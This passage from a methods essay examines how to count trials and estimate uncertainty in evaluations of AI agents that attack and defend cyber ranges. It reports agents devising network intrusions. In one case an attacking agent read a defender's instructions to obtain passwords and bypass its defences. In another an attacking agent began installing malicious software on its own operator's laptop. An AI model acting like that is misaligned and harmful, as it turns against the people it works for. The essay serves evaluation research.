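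The mistake was in the range, so the shortcut was open in every run on that configuration, whether or not the agent used it. AISI treats it as a change to the models' starting position, which affects how all the results should be interpreted. According to Thesis9, AISI concluded that the models had effectively started from "assumed compromise", where the attacker already has a foothold inside. The models still had no login credentials.

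If the mistake had affected only some runs, an analyst could compare them with the others. Since every run had the same router, there is no comparison group. Suppose that an agent can succeed only by getting inside and then taking over the research network. Its success rate on the network as AISI intended it would be

P(success) = P(gets inside) × P(takes over the research network, once inside)

If all 12 successful runs used the shortcut, the lower limit of 74% applies only to the second probability, and the first could be anything from 0 to 100%. With 120 successes in 120 runs, the lower limit would rise to 97%, but the runs would still provide no information about the first probability.

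The mistake doesn't necessarily explain the gap between the generations, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same shortcut and still failed. It could have widened the gap if only the newer models found the shortcut. Network logs could show which runs used it, but only new runs on a corrected range can show how the models would do without it. In the next version, AISI plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start with a foothold inside.

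Deliberate choices about a range's setup affect every run in the same way. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes login secrets harder to steal, because it did not work well on the simulated machines. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Either could have made all the runs easier, and Zorz lists both among the limits AISI acknowledged.

### From one range to other networks

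Even so, Zero Energy is enough to support some important claims. According to Thesis9, one of OpenAI's criteria for rating a model's hacking ability "Critical" is that the model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. One genuine success is enough to support such a claim. AISI says its results support OpenAI's rating.

The router mistake matters more for this claim than the small number of ranges, because it raises doubt about how well hardened the target was. The agents still had to defeat the internal systems without a planted route. AISI reports that the agents formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its earlier ranges. This seems to be good evidence of the capability, at least for an attacker who starts with a foothold.

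The best additional evidence for the claim that the newer models are better attackers in general comes from different targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol did not identify, some of them in widely used software. Those results don't depend on the router in Zero Energy, so they provide evidence of general ability that another dozen runs on the range could not.

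A claim about how often GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on other networks is much harder to support. Suppose, for illustration, that AISI had drawn Zero Energy at random from a population of similar undefended networks. Suppose too that the model's true success rates across those networks follow a beta distribution with ρ = 0.3. The lower ends of the exact intervals would then be:

| Result | Success rate on this network | Average success rate across networks |
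|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 runs on one network | 74% | 37% |
| 120 of 120 runs on one network | 97% | 64% |
| 12 of 12 runs, each on a different network | – | 74% |

Under these assumptions, about 600 straight successes on one network would give the same lower limit as 12 successes on 12 different networks. At the median cost of $168 per run, those runs would cost about $100,000. That may be less than the cost of building 11 more ranges, but the limit would depend on the assumed ρ and the shape of the distribution, neither of which could be tested with runs on one network. If the model always beats some networks and never beats the others, 600 successes on one network count as a single trial, and the lower limit is 2.5%.

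AISI set out to build Zero Energy as a difficult network rather than drawing one at random. This makes successes against it more informative, just as repeated failures against a weak defender team are more informative about the agent than failures against a strong one. If Zero Energy is harder to break into than most company networks, a model that always succeeds against it should usually succeed against them too.

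How well this argument applies to real networks depends on how closely Zero Energy resembles them. It is small and lacks cloud systems, real users, and the outdated equipment that companies often accumulate. As Thesis9 points out, a small network gives the attacker fewer ways in but also less to navigate. More runs on Zero Energy can't show which effect is stronger.

Repeated runs on a range without defenders also can't show how the model would fare against people who respond to an attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took more than 15 hours, which would give an alert defender team a long time to notice the attack. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team, so its results can't be used to estimate how often a team would have stopped the agent.

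### Many attackers on one range

Sampling many attackers has the same limitation if they all face one range. In September 2026, the Russian cyber-exercise platform Standoff 365 and the training company CyberED tested 310 AI agents. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* that 33 completed the full training chain. The success rate was 10.6%, with an exact confidence interval of about 7% to 15% if the agents count as independent.

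If the entrants built their agents separately, these 310 attempts sampled differences between attackers, which AISI's 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra did not. The result can therefore support a claim about how often agents of this kind complete this particular chain. But if many entrants used the same underlying model or copied one another's code, their agents would tend to fail together. The analyst should then cluster the results by model or shared code, which would probably widen the interval.

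Antipov presents the result as a sign of the technology's limits, and it may be. But one unusually difficult step in the chain could also have stopped most of the 277 agents that failed, and the same agents might have done much better on a chain without that step.

Testing on several ranges addresses this problem. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) presents an open set of ranges for measuring AI attackers and reports that current systems' results vary a lot from run to run. If chance accounts for much of the variation in results, ρ (the correlation between runs on the same range) is lower, and it is worth doing more runs on each range.

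## Tests in which AI agents defend the range

Evaluators can avoid the expense of human defenders by having AI agents defend the range. In one of the experiments below, an AI defender cost as little as $1.31 for an hour-long session. However, a general claim about an attacker requires tests against many independent defenders, and repeated sessions with the same software count as only one.

### What counts as a new AI defender

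The attacker has a true success rate, θ_i, against defender i, and the results of individual runs vary by chance. For an AI defender, θ_i depends on the model, its prompt, its tools and where on the network it works. A new session with the same settings may end differently by chance, but θ_i is unchanged, so the session is another run against the same defender.

Psychologists who experiment on language models face the same problem. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists pseudoreplication among the common failures in such research. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that answers from fresh sessions may be independent draws from one model's possible outputs, but that counting them as separate participants inflates the effective sample size. Lin also recommends recording the model version and date, because providers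 sometimes update models without notice. An update during a test could replace the defender without the evaluator knowing.

Changing the model or the prompt can change θ_i greatly. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), AI agents attacked other AI agents rather than networks. In one scenario, Claude Opus succeeded in all 15 attempts against GPT-5.4 but in only 3 of 15 against another copy of Opus. In another, the order reversed, with 4 successes against GPT-5.4 and 12 against Opus. The attacker succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts against Gemini with one version of a prompt and in none with another version. A session with a new model or prompt therefore can't count as a repeat of an earlier session.

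Different models may still share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one data set, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on numerical estimates. At that level, 30 answers from different models provide about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

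Neither study involved network defence, but AI defenders could share blind spots in the same way. If most models forget to change the default password on a monitoring tool, testing several of them will give much the same result. A small sample is then enough for a claim about today's AI defenders, but if the claim also covers human teams, five models with the same blind spot count as fewer than five independent defenders.

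A company can also install identical copies of an AI defender on thousands of networks, which it can't do with a human team. An evaluator who wants to know how that product would perform across all of them needs to test only one copy, but on many networks.

### Flags taken from a defended network

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and defend the same networks at the same time. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked, and either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on a company's own computers, defended. Two of the networks, EquifaxSmall (6 machines) and EnterpriseA (30 machines), came from the open-source platform MHBench. Each machine held a flag, a secret token that the attacker had to find within an hour.

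The researchers tried three placements: one agent on a single machine, a separate agent on every machine, or one agent on a central computer with full control over all the others. On EnterpriseA, they tried the single-machine defence in three positions. In the last two columns of the table, the defender is Opus 4.6.

| Network | Placement | Flags taken, Opus 4.6 defending | Flags taken, alias2-mini defending | Published defence success | Reduction from undefended session |
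|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EquifaxSmall | No defender | 6/6 | 6/6 | – | – |
| EquifaxSmall | One web server | 4/6 | 4/6 | 33% | 33% |
| EquifaxSmall | Every machine | 0/6 | 0/6 | 100% | 100% |
| EquifaxSmall | Central control | 0/6 | 0/6 | 100% | 100% |
| EnterpriseA | No defender | 20/30 | 20/30 | – | – |
| EnterpriseA | One web server | 18/30 | 18/30 | 40% | 10% |
| EnterpriseA | One database | 20/30 | 20/30 | 33% | 0% |
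| EnterpriseA | One employee machine | 21/30 | 20/30 | 30% | −5% |
| EnterpriseA | Every machine | 0/30 | 0/30 | 100% | 100% |
| EnterpriseA | Central control | 0/30 | 0/30 | 100% | 100% |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't state how many sessions each result represents. For EquifaxSmall, their appendix shows one timeline for each combination of model and placement, and they appear to compare both defending models with the same undefended session, so each result probably comes from a single session. They acknowledge that defence varies from run to run and that single runs are not enough to assess it.

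The defenders on EnterpriseA set the firewall on every machine to drop traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. This one policy accounts for the attacker's entire result of 0 out of 30, so the 30 failures are not independent. Treating them as separate trials in the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 10% on the attacker's success rate, while counting the session as one trial gives 95%. Flags are nested in sessions, just as steps are nested in runs. Having 30 defending agents doesn't change this, because they all used the same model and instructions and adopted the same policy.

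The attacker's successes were just as closely linked. All ten web servers had the same software flaw and the same default password. The attacker used keys stored on those servers, together with that password, to take control of ten employee machines. It never found the way into the ten databases. The 20 flags came from a few discoveries, and one more discovery might have added another ten.

Pooling flags also gives the largest networks the most weight. Without defenders, Opus 4.6 took 67 of 164 flags across eight MHBench networks, or 41%. It took every flag on four networks, some on two and apparently none on the other two. If each network counts equally, the average share of flags taken is about 62%.

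The attacker took no flags in any of the eight combinations of network, model and placement where the defence covered every machine. This is good evidence that such a defence can shut out this attacker on these two networks, especially as the mechanism is clear. It's less clear whether ordinary users could still reach the servers. The defenders were told to keep services running, but the score counted only flags.

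The published success rates also give defenders credit for flags that the attacker would not have taken even without a defender. They count every flag left at the end, so the score on EnterpriseA would be 33% with no defence. The defender on the database machine also scored 33%, because the attacker took 20 flags, the same number as with no defence. When Opus 4.6 defended an employee machine, the attacker took 21 flags, one more than with no defence, and the defender still scored 30%.

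Comparing each result with the undefended session, as in the last column, removes this problem. But with one session per result, a difference of one flag could easily be luck. The drop from 20 flags to 18 is better explained by the defender cutting its web server off from the network, which locked the defender out too and removed the attacker's route to one employee machine.

### Company and military networks

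The researchers also ran tests on two networks from a commercial provider, both smaller but more complex than EnterpriseA, and counted the machines the attacker took over. On the first, a simulated company network, they report that an Opus 4.6 defender reduced the count by 45%, from 11 machines to 6. The 11 comes from whichever of two undefended sessions went better for the attacker. In the other, some workstations crashed and the attacker took only 6 of the 13 machines it could find, the same number as in the defended session.

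The evidence that the defender slowed the attack is better. The defended session lasted more than 12 hours, while the two undefended sessions lasted about four and five hours. The defender had changed the passwords, so the attacker had to recover the new ones from monitoring logs. However, when alias2-mini defended the same network, the attacker took 11 machines in under five hours. One session per model is too few to tell how much of the difference between the two defenders was luck.

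On the second network, a military scenario, the attacker took over no machines against either defender. Opus 4.6 detected the attack and blocked it within 48 minutes. But alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own computer and watched the wrong part of the network. In that test, the attacker failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts, so the result is evidence more about the network than about the defender.

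The attacker also had much more time in the test without defenders. It needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over this network, while the two defended sessions lasted about seven hours and under five hours. A fairer comparison for the defended sessions, in which it took no machines, is the first undefended session, in which it took three in just over four hours.

### Attack-and-defence contests

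When AI agents attack and defend at once, each contest produces two results, one per team. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 such contests on the training platform Hack The Box. In each 15-minute contest, two teams received identical vulnerable machines. Each team had one agent to attack the other team's machine and another to defend its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

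The defending agents patched at least one flaw in 25 of 46 team results (54.3%). The attacking agents gained initial access, meaning a first foothold on the opposing machine, in 13 of 46 (28.3%). Balassone and colleagues compared the two rates with Fisher's exact test, which treats all 92 outcomes as independent, and reported p = 0.0193. They recognised that the outcomes were paired, but argued that assuming independence was "more conservative" and that a paired analysis would only strengthen the result.

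The effect on precision depends on which outcomes are correlated. If patching and access tend to rise and fall together, subtracting one from the other cancels some of their shared variation, which makes the comparison more precise. But if the two teams in a contest tend to get the same result, 46 team results contain less information than 46 independent ones.

In the published results, the two teams in a contest tended to have the same outcome. Their patching results matched in 16 of 23 contests, when about 12 matches would be expected by chance, and their access results matched in 18, when about 14 would be expected. These figures correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.4 for patching and 0.5 for access. The correlation between patching and access is much weaker, at about 0.13. A machine with an obvious flaw may be easy both to patch and to attack, but a successful patch can also keep the other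 team out.

The paper lists every team's results, so the comparison can be repeated with different units:

| Analysis | Independent units | Gap, in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every outcome separate (Fisher's exact test) | 92 outcomes | 26 | 0.019 |
| Each team's attack paired with its own defence (McNemar's test) | 46 teams | 26 | 0.017 |
| One difference per contest (paired t-test) | 23 contests | 26 | 0.03 |
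| Contests clustered by machine | 19 machines | 26 | 0.065 |
| One average per machine | 19 machines | 16 | 0.19 |

The researchers' argument holds for McNemar's test, which uses only the teams where one agent succeeded and the other failed. In 17 teams only the defender succeeded, and in 5 only the attacker did. But this test still treats the two teams in a contest as independent. If the contest is the unit of analysis, the evidence is weaker than reported but still significant at the usual 5% level.

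The last two rows account for machines that appeared more than once. The paper's text lists 20 machine configurations, three of them repeated, but its results table lists 19 names, four of which appear twice. If contests on machines with the same name share the same flaws, the machine is a better unit of analysis than the contest for claims about other machines.

Three of the repeated machines, Circus, Opera and Illogical, account for almost the whole gap. In their six contests, the defenders patched a flaw in all 12 team results and the attackers gained access in one. In the other 17 contests, the defenders succeeded in 13 of 34 team results and the attackers in 12. This comparison shows how much the overall gap depends on which machines the platform happened to draw twice, though excluding machines after seeing their results would be a poor way to test a hypothesis.

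The evidence that attack and defence are equally hard is weaker still. When Balassone and colleagues also required defenders to keep every service fully available, the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9%, not significantly different from the attackers' 28.3%. Even assuming independence, the interval for the difference runs from 14 points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers', so either side could have a substantial advantage. In a shorter version of the paper, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) nevertheless wrote that the results "decisively challenge" claims that AI favours attackers.

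All the contests also used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, as both attacker and defender, as the researchers acknowledge. A claim about AI attackers and defenders in general would require tests of other models, no matter how many more contests were run with this one.

### Defenders that always make the same choice

Some AI defenders don't vary by chance. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran 134 two-hour episodes on a simulated network of 37 machines, about 30 for each of four defender types. One type did nothing, as a baseline. Another responded to every alert according to a hand-written rule. The other two, both called Vejde, had learned by trial and error in a simulator (reinforcement learning), one of them with false and missing alerts mixed in.

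All the defenders were deterministic, so the same record of events always led to the same action. The results still varied because an automated attack tool called Lore could take different routes, and in some episodes simulated office workers triggered false alerts. Repeated episodes averaged out this variation but did not add defenders, and the study had only four, one of them inactive.

Lore had two settings. "Guided" kept to the machines on the fastest route to its target, while "Exploratory" moved more randomly. The researchers scored each episode by adding the damage from the attack to the disruption from the defence. The average costs with simulated workers present were as follows, with lower figures better:

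| Defender | Guided attacker | Exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Hand-written rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Vejde | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Vejde trained with false and missing alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The measured cost of doing nothing was about half that of using the best AI defender against the Guided attacker, but higher against the Exploratory attacker. A claim about how a defender copes with attackers in general needs replication across attackers, and this study had two settings of one tool. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer defender, which combines fixed rules with a language model, against seven attack chains on two ranges. Seven chains cover more kinds of attack, but repeated runs of the same chain would not add to that number.

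More episodes would still help with some comparisons. The best AI defender's costs against the Exploratory attacker had a standard deviation of 4,745. If the researchers divided their episodes evenly, each average for an AI defender in the table is based on about eight episodes. The standard error here would then be about 1,700, and the defender's advantage of 2,278 over doing nothing would be only about 1.4 standard errors. More episodes could settle whether the advantage is real for this defender, attacker and network.

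Each of the five human operators defended the network once, three against the Guided attacker and two against the Exploratory one. They were better than the AI agents at ignoring false alerts. Their episodes also included five different defenders, more than in all the AI episodes combined.

Nyberg and colleagues also varied the network by randomly removing up to three particular machines before each episode. This tests whether the defenders still work when the list of machines changes. Many earlier defenders of this kind assumed a fixed list and would have needed retraining.

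Removing up to three machines had no significant effect on any defender's results. However, the Guided attacker would have ignored those three machines, and about 30 episodes per defender may be too few to detect a modest effect. The removals also produce at most eight variants of one network. These variants have the same firewall, the same monitoring system and most of the same machines, so they provide little evidence about networks with a different design.

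### Faults in the test equipment

A fault in the test equipment can end or distort many sessions at once. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had this problem on Dante, a Hack The Box training lab with 15 machines, 27 flags and no AI defender. When Claude Opus 4.5 attacked it alone, eight of ten runs captured at most one flag because of lost connections, frozen tools and similar failures. They reported the best run, which captured eight flags, and explained the failures in a footnote.

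The best of ten runs is a poor estimate of typical performance, and here only two of the ten runs were completed. The best score tends to rise with the number of completed runs. If a run were equally likely to score anything from 0 to 27 flags, the best of two would average about 18 and the best of ten about 25. Comparing two models' best scores therefore favours the one with more completed runs. Opus 4.6 took 14 flags on the same lab, but the paper does not give its number of attempts.

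A fault that makes few requests fail can still affect a large share of long runs. In Erdem's test, the overload made only 8% of Claude Sonnet 4's requests fail, but it cut short 39 of the model's 100 runs.

Other faults change the contest without stopping it. In one defended session run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attacker read the defender's instructions on a computer the two agents shared, found administrator passwords in them, and used these to bypass the defences. The researchers then moved the agents to separate machines. If they had missed the leak, every later session could have had the same weakness, making the defender look consistently poor.

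Nyberg and colleagues made the opposite mistake for a time, crediting the defenders with stopping the attacker, Lore, when a fault had left it ineffective for several rounds. They discovered the problem only when a defender that did nothing also performed very well. From then on, they began each day with an undefended episode to check that the attacker worked.

That check could not detect every shared fault. The machine where Lore started was supposed to run monitoring software, but a technical mistake left it without any, and nobody noticed until the evaluation was over. As a result, the defenders could not see what happened on that machine or remove the attacker from it in any episode. The check would not have revealed this, because the attacks worked normally.

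## Exercises with live human defenders

Human defenders remember earlier attacks, get tired and change how they work, whereas an evaluator can restore an AI defender to the same state before every session. One run against a human team can therefore affect the next, even if the evaluator resets every machine in between. Runs against a human team may be correlated because of their order as well as because they share a team.

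### How one run changes the next

If an agent always opens with the same kind of scan, the defenders may recognise it by the third run, and the agent's success rate will then fall. But what the defenders learn can also mislead them. If the agent goes for the mail server in the first five runs, they may concentrate on that server and miss an attack on the backups in the sixth.

Defender fatigue should usually help the agent, because analysts read alerts more slowly in the tenth hour of a shift. But it could hurt the agent if a tired analyst disconnects any suspicious machine instead of investigating it.

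Defenders also change their rules after an alert. A new rule might block one of the agent's tools in every later run, or flag so much ordinary traffic that the defenders miss the next attack among the false alarms.

Runs that overlap in time can also affect each other, because they share the same defenders even when each run has its own copy of the range. Two simultaneous attacks divide the defenders' attention, which should make both more likely to succeed. But the first alert may put the team on guard and lead it to lock down both networks.

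A run's outcome can depend as much on the result of the run before it as on its place in the sequence. The same attack will probably work again if the team never noticed it, because the team has nothing to learn from. If the team catches the agent, it can write a rule that makes the next run more likely to fail. Successes and failures then come in streaks. But if the evaluator explains every successful attack to the team afterwards, each success may make the next one less likely.

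Let a be the agent's chance of success straight after a success, and b its chance straight after a failure. If only the previous run matters, the correlation between neighbouring runs is r = a − b. Over many runs, the variance of the success rate is the naive variance multiplied by about

(1 + r) / (1 − r)

Suppose the agent succeeds in half of its runs overall, with a = 75% and b = 25%, so that r = 0.5. Forty runs are then worth about 14 independent ones, and the standard error is about 13 percentage points instead of the 8 calculated by treating all forty as independent. If a = 25% and b = 75%, the standard error is about 5 points, so 8 is too large.

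These figures apply to claims about that one team. For a claim about other teams, the between-defender variance comes on top.

Carry-over can also change what the average measures. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success against a team that has never caught it, but the first time the team catches it, someone writes a rule that stops every later run. On average the agent succeeds once before the team catches it, so its average success rate over 40 runs is 2.5%. That rate is accurate for a team that faces the agent 40 times and can learn from each run, but a company facing the agent for the first time has a 50% chance of losing.

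Only the first run against each team measures how well that team defends against a surprise attack. The earlier calculation that favoured about 15 runs per team assumed that runs leave the defenders unchanged. If defenders improve with practice, the extra runs measure how well a practised team defends, and an evaluator interested in surprise attacks should spend the money on more teams.

With many teams, analysing team averages still gives a valid standard error, because each team's order effects influence only its own average. This works only if the teams don't share information during the test.

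### Resets, washout, run order and blinding

A reset removes whatever the agent left on the machines. The evaluator can restore the original alert rules too, but an analyst who has written a rule once can write it again in minutes. Undoing the team's changes also makes the test less realistic, since a real team would keep them.

Drug researchers who give the same patients two treatments in turn leave a washout period between them so that the first can wear off. Similarly, a day or two between attacks should let defenders recover from fatigue, but it does much less to remove the effects of learning, because people may remember a distinctive attack for months. A longer gap also gives other things time to change. If half the analysts have left by the next run, the evaluator is arguably testing a new team on the same equipment.

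Randomising the run order helps when two models take turns against the same defenders. If model A always went first, model B would always face a more experienced team. However, defenders still carry what they learn into later runs, and they may learn more from one model's attacks than from the other's.

Suppose two models, A and B, each succeed 50% of the time against defenders who have seen neither. A is noisy, and a team that has faced it learns enough to cut the next attacker's chance of success to 30%. The team learns nothing from B, which is quiet. If many teams face both models once, half of them starting with A, then A averages 50% and B averages 40%. Testing more teams this way would only make the false gap look more convincing. Comparing only first runs removes the gap but discards half the data. An evaluator with a single team would have only one usable run.

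Blinding means keeping people unaware of facts that could influence them. Defenders who don't know about a test can't prepare for it or watch more closely than usual. A judge who doesn't know which model attacked can't favour one when deciding whether a run succeeded. But somebody on the defending side usually has to know about the test in case the attack damages real systems. Repeated runs also tend to reveal the test, because most teams will suspect an exercise after the fifth attack with the same tools.

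Hiding from defenders whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent may not work for long either, because they can practise telling the two apart. Defenders had to do this as part of the October 2026 exercise run by Standoff, the Russian platform that had tested 310 agents a month earlier. Antipov reports that one team, beCloud, won a special award for identifying the source of the attacks most accurately.

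### One red team at two organisations

Even with perfect controls, results from one team would be a poor guide to others if teams differ a lot. Some of the best evidence that they do comes from CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In August 2026, it published a comparison of two organisations that its red team, testers who act as attackers, had attacked at the same time.

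A red team used nearly identical methods against two organisations, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). Organisation A, from the government services sector, never noticed the attack. At Organisation B, a water utility, the red team reached three computers through deceptive emails, and the utility isolated them within 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

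Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that security staff at organization A were receiving thousands of false alarms, many of them rated more serious than the alerts from the real intrusion. The staff examined some of the real alerts but couldn't work out who owned the system involved and marked them as false alarms. Organization A also had several security teams with different detection products, and none could see what the others saw. The red team read the staff's emails to find out whether anyone had noticed the intrusion.

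At B, the staff investigated alerts and worked with engineers to wipe and reinstall affected machines. Their response forced the red team to continue under an "assume breach" model, in which testers start from a foothold the organisation gives them. When the red team later reached a machine that restricted access to the industrial control network, B's staff quarantined it.

The difference between the two organisations depends on the measure of success. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that the red team gained initial access to both and eventually took full control of both networks. The organisations don't differ on those measures, but they had opposite results on detection. An evaluator therefore needs to choose an outcome before discussing between-defender variance.

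Full control also meant something different at B, because the red team was working under the assume-breach model by then. As with Zero Energy's router, the result shows only what an attacker can do once inside.

Suppose CISA had attacked only A, 20 times, and nothing had changed between attacks. If A had detected none of them, the exact 95% interval for the detection rate would run from 0% to 17%. Twenty attacks on B under the same conditions, all detected, would give an interval of 83% to 100%. The two intervals don't overlap, yet either one would have looked like precise evidence about how well organisations detect this red team.

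Paganini attributes the difference entirely to detection and response. The evidence from A's own emails supports this, but the attacks weren't quite the same. At A, the red team broke into a web application and used it to send deceptive emails from a trusted internal address. If the emails at B came from outside, its staff had an easier job. The networks also had different weaknesses, so the comparison is between teams together with their networks. That is the right unit for a claim about organisations, but it doesn't show how much of the difference was due to the people.

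In an earlier assessment, CISA (2023) reported that an organisation with a "mature cyber posture" never detected the red team, even when the testers tried to provoke a response. An evaluator who relied on this organisation's reputation would have wrongly concluded that an attacker who succeeded there could beat a strong defence.

Only one of the three organisations detected the attack. They weren't a random sample, because CISA decides whom to assess and which results to publish, and the attackers were people rather than AI systems. Even if they had been a random sample, the interval for the detection rate would be about 1% to 91%. Still, these results make it hard to argue that ρ for detection is close to zero.

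### ARTEMIS and a live university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) had the opposite design, with many attackers and one target. Ten security professionals and several AI agents looked for flaws in a US university's computer science networks, which contained about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets. One of the agents was ARTEMIS, the researchers' own system, in which a supervising model directs smaller agents.

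Real staff looked after the live network, but they weren't trying to stop the attackers. The IT department knew about the test, and one of its members monitored the logs for problems during the agents' sessions. When the university's defences flagged an action they would normally have blocked, staff approved it by hand. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore lacked authentic defensive conditions.

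Each approval let an attack continue that the university might otherwise have cut short. The scores measure what the attackers could find with permission, but not how often this IT department would have stopped them. A record of when each attacker first needed an approval would help estimate this by showing how far each had got before the defenders would have stepped in. It still couldn't show how an attacker would have reacted to being blocked.

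The researchers scored each flaw by its severity and technical difficulty. The professionals earned between 25.4 and 111.4 points, averaging about 61. Treating each person as one trial gives a 95% interval of about 41 to 82 for that average. The interval applies only to similar people on this network.

ARTEMIS ran once in each of two configurations. The better one used several models as supervisors and scored 95.2, placing second overall and ahead of nine of the ten professionals. The other used GPT-5 throughout and scored 53.2. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the strength of the models, which is plausible, but one run of each isn't enough to rule out luck. They say their samples were too small for hypothesis tests with adequate power.

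The network's particular flaws also affected the ranking. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over a Windows machine through a remote-control page in a web browser. ARTEMIS works through text commands and struggled with that page. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had abandoned because their browsers would not load its outdated login page. ARTEMIS set its command-line tool to ignore the security warning.

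A break-in of this kind was worth 14 points. If the university had retired the old server the week before, and ARTEMIS's better configuration had scored 14 points less, that configuration would have come fourth instead of second. If the university had instead removed the remote-control page, the professional in third place would have lost 10 points, and ARTEMIS's lead over that professional would have grown.

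The order of the sessions could matter too. The researchers worked with IT staff to patch the flaws that attackers found, and any patch between two sessions would have left the later attacker with fewer flaws to find. But early patching can't explain why ARTEMIS missed four flaws that people had found, because it later found each of them at least once when the researchers gave it hints.

The study's GPT-5 configuration cost only $291 for 16 hours, but because the network was live, a researcher had to watch every agent session in case it damaged something. This is a practical reason to use copies of a network, which Lin and colleagues propose for future work.

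### Competitions with many human teams

Cyber defence competitions already bring together separate human teams, which are what evaluators find hardest to get. In April 2026, ten student teams of eight, each the winner of a regional contest, competed in the final of the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (NCCDC). An eleventh team consisted of up to 32 of Anthropic's AI agents. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes two days of attacks by security professionals, some of whom directed their own AI agents. Dakota State University won (Dakota State University, 2026), and the AI team finished seventh.

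This single event had 11 defender teams and multiple attackers. qweary (2026), in *NCCDC Nationals 2026*, describes a red team of roughly 30 people and an assignment to attack one of the strongest student teams. According to The Star, two attackers took on the AI team while others attacked the students. A team's placing therefore depends partly on who attacked it, and a low placing could mean weak defenders or unusually good attackers. If every attacker had spent some time on every team, the organisers could have separated the defenders' skill from the attackers' skill.

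The attacking agents also had human help. Their operators gave them particular tasks and watched for mistakes, such as when one agent began installing malicious software on its own operator's laptop. Any success was the joint work of a person and a set of agents, so it can't be used to estimate what an agent would do unsupervised.

An analyst also cannot count each break-in as a separate trial. One agent noticed that a team had installed new software, found the software's default password in a database, broke into the machine and shared the password with the other agents. Any later break-ins with that password would have followed from the same discovery. The safest unit of analysis is the whole two-day attack on one team.

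Attackers also have to divide their time between teams, so what happens to one team can affect the others. Anthropic entered Claude as a defender in two earlier contests in the same series. In an eight-hour qualifier in February 2025, Claude placed 10th of 28 teams, but the red team attacked Claude less aggressively than it attacked the human teams. In a regional final the following month, with 16 hours of attacks over two days, Claude placed 6th of 9. The human teams in that final also had to defend physical equipment, such as security cameras, but Claude didn't. If attackers ease off one team to concentrate on another, the teams' results are no longer independent, and clustering by team doesn't correct for that.

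Standoff's October exercise had suitable defenders but didn't measure how often attacks succeeded. Teams from banks, retailers, telecoms companies and other organisations spent a single eight-hour session reconstructing attacks by people and AI agents. Antipov names the top three teams but doesn't say how many took part. The organisers scored teams on the quality of their investigations and the business losses they avoided. A team could score well by explaining an attack that had already succeeded, so the ranking can't be converted into attackers' success rates.

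At a larger Standoff event in the summer, 23 attacking teams caused 245 "critical events" (successful attacks), and the defenders identified 551 incidents. These are totals for the whole event. Treating the 245 events as independent trials would be sacrificial pseudoreplication.

NATO's Crossed Swords exercise, held in Tallinn in November 2026, concentrates on attackers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* that it brought AI agents into training for offensive operations. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO staff built and deployed agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise that same month. An exercise that trains people to use agents in an attack is not designed to measure how defender teams differ.

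NATO's other large exercise, Locked Shields, is a better model. *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-day event in which many national teams each defend more than 140 machines against a common red team. The organisers score every team on how well it resists attacks, reports incidents and keeps services running. Dijk and colleagues also published data from a rehearsal for the 2024 exercise, with more than 6 million log entries. Those entries could help train an AI defender, but they all come from one event, so they count as only one observation for a claim about other exercises.

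For the NCCDC and Standoff's October exercise, The Star and Antipov report placings but not how often attacks succeeded against each team. To support a claim about human defenders, an exercise would need to set one AI agent, with fixed settings, against several human teams and publish the result for each, and none of the exercises described above did so.

A competition could fairly easily provide ten trials if the same agent attacked each of ten student teams once, without human help and without carrying anything over from one run to the next. Five successes would give an exact 95% interval of 19% to 81% for the average success rate. Ten failures would put the upper limit on that rate at 26%, using the same one-sided calculation as for the 30 failures against one team.

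Even this sample would consist of regional champions who knew an attack was coming. Such teams are probably harder to surprise than an ordinary company's night shift. If they all defended copies of one network, the result would still depend on that network's flaws.

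## How published AI cyber evaluations report uncertainty

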